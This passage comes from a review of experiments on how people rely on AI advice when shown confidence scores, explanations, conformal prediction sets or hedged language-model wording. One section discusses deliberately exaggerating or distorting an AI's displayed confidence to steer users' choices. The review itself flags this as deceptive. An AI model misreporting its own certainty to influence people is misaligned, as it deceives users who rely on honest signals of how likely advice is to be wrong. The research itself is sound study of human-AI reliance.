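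The statement about overall accuracy did little to help people tell right advice from wrong, because it was the same for every case. People who read it had about 32% higher odds of following right advice than people who saw only the AI's answer, but the estimated increase for wrong advice was just as large. The confidence score doubled the odds that people followed right advice and left their overall response to wrong advice about the same.

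That second result combines two opposite effects. The researchers had chosen eight wrong answers, four with low confidence scores and four with high ones. Showing the score cut people's odds of following a low-confidence wrong answer by 39%, but nearly tripled their odds of following a high-confidence one. It also helped people accept more right answers.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table. Both the confidence group and the similar-cases group did significantly better than the people without AI, but the researchers recruited those people separately instead of assigning them at random. They did randomly assign participants to the confidence group and the group that saw only the AI's answer. The 3.5-point gap between those two groups is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. A joint test of all five groups falls just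 short of statistical significance.

Behzad and colleagues' result is also compatible with the lack of improvement in the earlier income experiment, which compared only 36 people who saw a score with 36 who did not. If its participants varied as much in ability as those in the 2025 study, it could easily have missed a gain of 3.5 points. The 2025 participants also had more to contribute, because they were almost as accurate as the AI, while the earlier ones were ten points behind it. With the confidence score, the 2025 participants did slightly better than either they or the AI did alone, getting about one more decision in forty right than the AI.

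In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from a study of 272 participants that matches this one. They report that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The 2025 results support the first point but do not show that figures for similar cases work better than ordinary confidence scores, which had a slightly higher average. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw figures for similar cases had about 1.9 times the odds of following a confident error, and those who saw confidence scores had 2.8 times the odds. The difference between the two displays was not significant.

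A system's accuracy on similar cases is also a kind of confidence score, because it estimates how likely the current answer is to be right. Zhang and colleagues had already described their scores as the AI's record on similar people. The better display for a hospital may depend mainly on which calculation gives the more accurate number, but none of these experiments tested that with physicians.

### Confidence scores and explanations

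Many designers show people an explanation of the AI's answer instead of a score, hoping that a bad answer will come with an unconvincing explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried this with nine further participants, who saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the AI towards predicting a high or low income. The chart had no noticeable effect on which answers people accepted, although with so few participants only a large effect would have been noticeable.

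Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied explanations in more detail, using science and engineering students. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel to find. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence in their own answers, though it did not make them more accurate.

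The students' initial confidence also affected whether they adopted the AI's answer. When it differed from their own, they adopted it 82% of the time if they had given their answer the lowest confidence rating, and 36% of the time if they had given it the highest.

The researchers then compared explanations with confidence scores in two larger experiments, one using visual puzzles and one using logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Each group had 20 students. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. In the confidence groups, students saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. Besides overall accuracy, the researchers measured error recovery, which is how often students answered correctly when the AI was wrong. This is stricter than counting rejected advice, because a student can reject a wrong answer and choose another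 wrong one.

| Task and display | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

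On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of the 80 wrong answers their group met, compared with 13 of 80 for students who saw explanations. But in the latest revision of the paper, the overall difference in error recovery between the four groups with AI help is just short of significance (p = .055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. Some of the difference could be due to the systems and not to what the students saw.

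The probabilities contained information that students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's own response otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with the students' 60.5%. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards from the same responses, so this is not an independent test.

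The logic questions gave the opposite result. Students who saw AI-written explanations did significantly better than every other group and were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Those who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

One likely reason is that the model's scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones on this task. The model, ChatGPT-5, often gave wrong answers a very high probability. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than a visual pattern, because the reader can compare the explanation directly with the question. They could not separate these causes, because the task, the models and the quality of the explanations all changed together. The results suggest that a score is worth showing when it separates right answers from wrong ones well, and that an explanation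 is worth showing when people can check it. They do not establish that either is better in general.

### Percentages and labels

Developers can present the same estimate in several ways. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies, such as "8 times out of 10", because earlier work had found that people understand them better than probabilities. Rechkemmer and Yin showed a decimal and then restated it as a percentage chance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts saw a label with a rounded percentage, for example "low (65%)".

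Labels such as "low" and "medium" are quick to read but can mislead. On a true-or-false question, an answer labelled "low" confidence may still have a 65% chance of being right. A person who is right 60% of the time should usually accept it, but the label may encourage them to reject it. Labels also hide differences within each category. If "medium" covers everything from 70% to 85%, someone who is right 78% of the time cannot tell whether a medium-confidence answer is more likely to be right than their own.

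None of the experiments described here gave one group a label and another group a number for the same answers, so they do not show which format works better. Rechkemmer and Yin acknowledge that wording such as "likely correct" might have changed their results. A related problem arises when language models hedge in ordinary sentences.

### Sets of possible answers

Instead of showing a score, a system can also give one answer when it is confident and several when it is unsure. Conformal prediction chooses these sets of answers so that they contain the right one at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%.

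The simplest version needs a collection of past cases with known answers. For each case, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtracts it from one. The result is large when the model was badly wrong. The developer then finds a cut-off $\hat q$ that about 90% of these results do not exceed. For a new case $x$, the set contains every answer $y$ whose result would be below the cut-off:

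$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-p(y\mid x)<\hat q\,\}$$

Suppose there are 99 past cases and the 90th smallest result is 0.85. The system then lists every answer it gives a probability above 15%. If it gives 92% to "fox" and 5% to "dog", the person sees only "fox". If it gives 45% to "fox", 30% to "dog", 20% to "wolf" and 5% to "cat", the person sees the first three. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

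*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested a refined version of this method on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

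| Task | AI's accuracy alone | Average size of conformal set | Sets containing the right answer | Gain in human accuracy over sets of three, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% | 0.7 |

People did significantly better with conformal sets on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. The advantage was greatest when the set had only one answer. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the names task.

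The sets also did not guarantee complementarity. On emotions and names, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. On objects, people without help were more accurate than the AI.

This experiment supports using sets that vary in size over sets of a fixed size. It did not compare sets with confidence scores, because no group saw a percentage for each answer. Participants saw an overall figure, such as a 92% probability that the right answer was in the set, but it was the same whether the set had one answer or five. They could judge how uncertain the AI was about a particular case only from the size of the set.

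Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a smaller benefit. In a large online experiment, they compared showing people conformal sets with showing them the AI's single best answer or a fixed number of its top answers. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the AI was trained on, especially when the sets were small.

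Sets also leave more for the person to work out. Someone who sees a calibrated probability for each answer can choose the most likely one, or weigh how serious different mistakes would be. If they see "fox, dog or wolf", they don't know which animal the system rated most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best way to use a set is not well defined. It also notes that researchers still lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

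### Limits of these experiments

Nearly all the participants were laypeople or students doing short tasks for small rewards. Participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's study typically spent 17 minutes on 40 predictions and could win a dollar if one prediction, chosen at random, was correct. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a right answer and deducted two cents for a wrong one. People may treat a score differently when they have used it for months, have specialist knowledge, or will have to answer for a mistake, but these experiments do not show whether they would rely on it more or less.

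Participants often had unusually good opportunities to learn, as they did in Li and Steyvers's test with coloured dots. In the experiments by Zhang, Behzad and Cresswell and their colleagues, participants found out the right answer after every case, whereas overseers often do not.

Participants also saw many errors. The AI was wrong on 25% of the cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 20% in Behzad and colleagues', and 40% in Cohen and colleagues' two larger experiments. Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond. But people find it hard to keep watching when very little happens, as Bainbridge argued, so they might pay less attention to the scores of a system that rarely fails.

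Some experiments had no group that saw the AI's answer without any indication of its confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin compared high scores with low ones, so we cannot tell from their results whether people would have been better off with no score. Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with fixed sets and with no help, but not with a single answer from the AI. The experiments that did include such a group had between 18 and about 55 people in it, too few to reliably detect a gain of two or three percentage points.

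## Experiments in which the displayed confidence is wrong

Some researchers have set an AI's confidence scores themselves to compare accurate scores with distorted ones while keeping the AI's answers the same. Distorted scores usually made decisions worse, and people rarely noticed the distortion unless they kept finding out which answers were right. In a few experiments, however, exaggerated or overcautious scores helped.

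### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence score, and then made a final decision. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone, but its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each score was within 15 points of its group's average. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered a survey about the AI, and then judged 30 more. They never learned which answers were right.

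In the survey, participants said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one chose correctly, fewer than would be expected from random guessing. Most thought the scores were accurate. Their only hint of an error was their own disagreement with the AI, which was weak evidence because people working alone were right on only about 65% of the photographs.

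In a second experiment, with another 126 people, participants got more help during the practice. They read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example. They saw the right answer after each practice photograph, and at the end of the practice they saw how accurate they and the AI had been overall. They got no feedback on the final 30 photographs.

The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer in those final 30, of which the AI got 21 right and nine wrong. The numbers of switches are calculated from the percentages that Li and colleagues report.

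| AI's scores | Support in practice | Recognised the distortion | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | No | – | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Overconfident | No | 26% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Underconfident | No | 29% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Calibrated | Yes | – | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 74% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
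| Underconfident | Yes | 76% | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

With calibrated scores and no support, the gain of 11.9 points would take a typical participant from 65% to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. Distorting the scores by ten points removed 40% to 45% of that gain. Overconfidence led people to accept about one more wrong answer in 30 but no more right ones, probably because people with calibrated scores were already accepting most of the right answers they had missed. Underconfidence led them to accept about two fewer right answers.

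The support did not solve the problem. Only about three quarters of participants now identified the distortion correctly, even though they had just read what it was. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants who were told that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who had received no support, and they did not accept significantly more right answers. This is surprising because the statement described an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have encouraged people to accept more of its advice. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers, so they may see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

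The statement also gave people only the direction of the distortion, so they had to work out how far to adjust each score. If a developer knows the size of the error, it is simpler to correct the scores before anyone sees them, and the researchers prefer better calibration as the solution. They did not include a group that saw the AI's answers without scores, so we cannot tell whether a distorted score is worse than none.

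### Scores that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. People in a pilot study had answered about 26% correctly.

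For eight puzzles, the researchers labelled right advice "high" confidence and wrong advice "low", which they call calibrated. For seven others they reversed the labels, which they call miscalibrated. The remaining five puzzles had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

Under the usual definition, a calibrated system still gets one in five of its 80% answers wrong, but Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their comparison therefore also tests discrimination, which is how well the confidence labels separate right from wrong advice. The labels separate them perfectly in the eight calibrated puzzles (an AUROC of 1), but always give wrong advice higher confidence than right advice in the seven miscalibrated ones (an AUROC of 0).

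The 18-point gap shows how much people's decisions depend on whether the label happens to steer them towards the right answer. It does not show how much an organisation would gain by calibrating its scores, because no real system would produce only one kind of case. Even as a measure of the label's influence, the gap is uncertain, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, and the puzzles with miscalibrated labels may have been harder. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the 2-point gain could be smaller or larger than the gain from the AI's answers alone.

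The labels misled people in both directions. Fregosi and colleagues found that when people started with a right answer and saw wrong advice, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.14 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.46 on the miscalibrated ones. When people started with a wrong answer and saw right advice, the ratio of rejecting the advice to accepting it rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so people mostly rejected right advice that had a "low" label.

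That was harmful to people who could solve only about a quarter of the puzzles themselves. Participants' opinions of the AI also depended more on how much confidence it displayed than on whether that confidence was justified. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87. The average was 2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice.

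### Learning to correct the scores

People can learn to correct for a distorted score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence score. Participants judged only whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the animation was useless and people had to rely on the score. They found out after each of 50 rounds whether their judgment was correct.

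The AI was right half the time. One group saw ordinary scores, for which the best rule was to accept any answer above 50%. Another saw overconfident scores, for which the best cut-off was about 75%, and a third saw underconfident scores, for which it was about 25%. A fourth group saw reversed scores, which were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

| AI's scores | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
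|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people were as good at judging the overconfident and underconfident AIs as the ordinary one. The overconfident AI misled them at first. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early rounds, but only 19% in the last ten.

The reversed scores were much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. In the group with reversed scores, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

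To explain the difference, the researchers fitted a model of how each person interprets the scores. If the AI displays confidence $c$, the person believes that its chance of being right is $v$, where

$$\operatorname{logit}(v)=b+w\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

The number $b$ is baseline trust, which determines what the person makes of a displayed 50%. The number $w$ is sensitivity to the score. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes every score at face value, someone with $w=0$ ignores the scores, and someone with a negative $w$ treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each round, the person compares their belief with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

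$$b \leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v)$$

$$w \leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how large the adjustments are. Each person has separate rates for rounds the AI got right and rounds it got wrong.

People started with an average baseline trust $b$ of 0.60 and sensitivity $w$ of 0.69, so they took a displayed 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right, and a displayed 90% to mean 89%. If the overconfident AI then gives a wrong answer at 90%, the learning rates estimated for that group imply that $b$ falls to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59, and the person takes the next displayed 90% to mean 82%. After 50 rounds, the group's average $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and its average $w$ had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. These people now took a displayed 50% to mean only a 13% chance, but still regarded an answer at 90% as almost certainly right.

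To correct for overconfidence or underconfidence, people mainly have to change how much they trust the AI overall. With reversed scores, they have to give up the assumption that higher confidence means the AI is more likely to be right, so $w$ must fall below zero. The learners in that group reached an average $w$ of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped believing the scores but had not learned to use them in reverse. This supports the assumption in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theory that people will rarely discover a policy of trusting the AI less when its confidence is higher.

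### Why feedback makes a difference

These results are easier to reconcile given how much feedback participants received. Li and Steyvers gave feedback after each of the 50 rounds. In the experiments with city photographs, participants received feedback on at most ten practice photographs, and Fregosi and colleagues' procedure did not include telling participants the right answers.

Ten cases are too few to show that displayed confidence is off by ten points. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer cases right out of ten, so a person who sees seven right answers has little reason to doubt scores that average 80%. Someone would need to check roughly 140 cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy with a conventional statistical test. In the dots experiment, people working with the overconfident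 AI were right only 55% of the time over their first ten rounds, despite receiving feedback throughout.

The dots experiment had other advantages. The overconfident AI's scores averaged about 69% although it was right only half the time, so the distortion was nearly twice as large as in the city experiments. Its scores also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. Participants did not have to weigh the AI's answer against one of their own. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from feedback alone.

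Real overseers often work without this information. A radiologist who clears a scan may not find out for months that it showed a cancer, and a moderator who removes a post may hear about it again only if someone appeals. The feedback is also incomplete, because nobody rechecks most decisions. If an organisation collects enough correct answers for its staff to learn from, its developers can usually use them to recalibrate the scores, so that each new employee does not have to learn the correction.

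### Exaggerating scores on purpose

Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time reacts too weakly to accurate scores, following the AI only when its score is at least ten points higher than their own confidence. When the AI has a 75% chance of being right, they should follow it, but they won't if the displayed score is 75%, and they will if it is 85%.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating the displayed confidence helps. It used the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later analysed, which include dating paintings and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. People changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time after seeing it. The researchers used these responses to train a model that predicts whether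 a person will react to a piece of advice, and how strongly.

They then searched for the distortion that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original score for the AI's chosen answer, the displayed score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

Here $\beta$ raises all the scores and $\alpha$ stretches the differences between them. For example, with both set to 1, an original score of 60% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 96%. The AI's answers and the order of its scores stay the same, so discrimination does not change.

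The researchers first tested the exaggerated scores on 200 Americans, 50 for each task, and then on 100 people in Britain. Each person saw either the original scores or the exaggerated ones. In the British sample, the exaggerated scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data.

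However, the AI was more accurate than people on all four tasks, so any display that increases reliance has an advantage. On paintings, where the gain was largest, the AI was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the expected gain from exaggeration was 3.1 points when the AI was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time.

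This helps explain why overconfidence was harmful in the city experiments. The AI's 70% accuracy was only slightly better than people's 65%, so relying on it more led mainly to more wrong answers. Fregosi and colleagues' AI was far more accurate than its users, but on the miscalibrated puzzles the confidence labels were backwards, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the scores in the right order. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* presents the finding under a misleading title, because the AI's answers were no worse than before.

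In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, to decide how to adjust the displayed confidence. According to the version they used, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. To convey a 79% chance, a system should therefore display 90%. They tested this with forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. People's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with the adjusted scores than with ordinary calibrated ones, but people did not report trusting the model more. This does not show that the decisions were better. In the rain task, participants rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, which has no correct answer.

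The main objection to exaggerating an AI's confidence is that it deceives the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI "can mislead the user" and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues warn that a company could adjust confidence scores to steer people into choices that harm them. A person who has to answer for a decision can also reasonably expect to know how likely the advice was to be wrong.

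The benefit of exaggerated scores may also disappear once people get feedback. Participants in the exaggeration experiment got none on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the scores were too high. The dots experiment showed that people who do get feedback can learn to discount such scores. Telling users about the exaggeration could also backfire, since participants in the city experiments accepted good advice less often after reading that the AI was overconfident. Exaggeration is therefore most likely to keep working where users cannot check it, which is also where a mistake in the exaggeration would be hardest to notice.

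### Effects on people's own confidence

Scores can also change how confident people are in themselves, which matters because people compare the AI's confidence with their own when deciding whose answer to follow. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and gave their own answer and confidence before seeing any advice. The AI was right 80% of the time and its scores averaged 80.4%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated.

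While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's 80.4%, and it remained closer to that figure than at the start after the AI was gone. This happened whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decisions while people only watched. The confidence of people who learned the right answer after each prediction shifted less, and once the AI was gone it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

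The change was unhelpful for most participants, because they were right only about 64% of the time and were already too confident. Before they worked with the AI, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Among people who received AI advice, those whose confidence in themselves was worse calibrated rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions, although this is only a correlation.

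Li and colleagues think that people imitate the AI's confidence. They point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI was on average became less confident, so the AI did not make everyone more confident. But all the participants worked with an AI, so the experiment can't show how much their confidence would have changed with practice alone. Practice could matter, because *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who saw no AI advice also became more confident in themselves, especially if they had chosen to decline it.

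If people adopt an AI's level of confidence, an underconfident AI might help overconfident people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after making each estimate. Then they judged 180 images without AI predictions or feedback.

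The AI was right about 94% of the time, and all participants knew this. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly below 10% or above 90%. A third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". In the final test, only people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than at the start. Their expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points.

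These people had learned to give less extreme estimates in general, not to recognise which cells were difficult. All three groups became about 3 to 4 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. At the start, the novices were right only about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious AI's level of certainty suited their ability better than the recalibrated AI's. In the income experiment, by contrast, the drift did harm because the AI's confidence was well above what most people's accuracy justified.

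Which kind of distortion helps therefore depends on the purpose. Exaggerated scores led people to follow a more accurate AI while it was there, whereas cautious scores improved their judgment of their own reliability once it was gone. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty and proposes that systems keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any altered version they use for teaching. The experiment leaves open whether people would learn as much from scores they knew were deliberately cautious.

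## How people read a language model's expressions of certainty

The experiments described so far displayed confidence as a number, a label or a set of answers. Most chat systems display none of these, so users have to use an answer's wording, length and fluency to judge how likely it is to be right. The clearest cues are hedges, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that mark an answer as uncertain. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that people may find such phrases intuitive because they resemble ordinary human communication. Other cues are implicit. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the examples of details, backstory and claims of expertise.

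How much people rely on a language model's answer depends strongly on how the model words its certainty. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". Phrases in between are harder to rank. People relied on the answer 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's" but 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", though the two phrases mean much the same. The reported percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses, and this difference could be due to chance.

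### Internal confidence and people's belief

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option. For short trivia answers, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

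In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, but no confidence scores. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models made many errors.

| Model and type of question | Model's accuracy | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
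|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did only slightly better than chance. People's estimates were also much less well calibrated than the internal scores, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

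Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations convey more certainty than the internal scores indicate. Developers train chat models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may simply produce text that fits that choice. The experiments did not test either idea.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

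In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and the phrase stating how sure the model was.

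People believed the answers more with each step up in expressed certainty, and also when the explanations were longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference. AI-written explanations did help students with Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, perhaps because the students could check the argument against the question. Most people in this experiment lacked the knowledge to check explanations of specialist questions.

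Steyvers and colleagues reused data from the second experiment to estimate the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, such as when people had read "not sure" and internal confidence was low. For all three models, people's estimates in this subset were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though they were generally still less well calibrated than the internal scores. Because this was a simulation, it does not show how people would respond if a system always matched its wording to its confidence and they could learn to interpret its phrases.

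Matched wording also did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People could recognise a doubtful answer but rarely knew a better one. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

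A hedge may be more useful to people who can look up the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones given by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

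In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they appeared equally often on right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
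| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

Even randomly placed hedges helped, partly because the AI was right only half the time. People without it were right 74% of the time, so relying on it less generally improved accuracy. The hedges also seem to have made people more careful overall. Within the first-person group, accuracy was about 74% when the AI's answer had no hedge and 76% when it had one, a difference that was not significant. People did report searching the internet more often after a hedged answer (34% of the time, compared with 23%).

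People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, a drawback for its provider. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. Where an AI is more accurate than its users, being more cautious about its answers could also lower their accuracy.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions and chose whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

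| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges chosen from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

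With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. A precise description helped them because they could compare it with the instruction. People who also saw hedges on wrong placements did better still, about as well as those who could see the board.

But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to add those hedges, which a working system could not do. They therefore tested a version that added a hedge when the model spread its stated probabilities widely over the available pieces. These hedges picked out wrong answers only slightly better than chance, since 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements.

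People who saw these poorly placed hedges accepted right placements 18 percentage points less often than people who saw only descriptions, and wrong ones 7 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that poorly placed hedges are worse than none. But the people who saw them were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges with the same wording.

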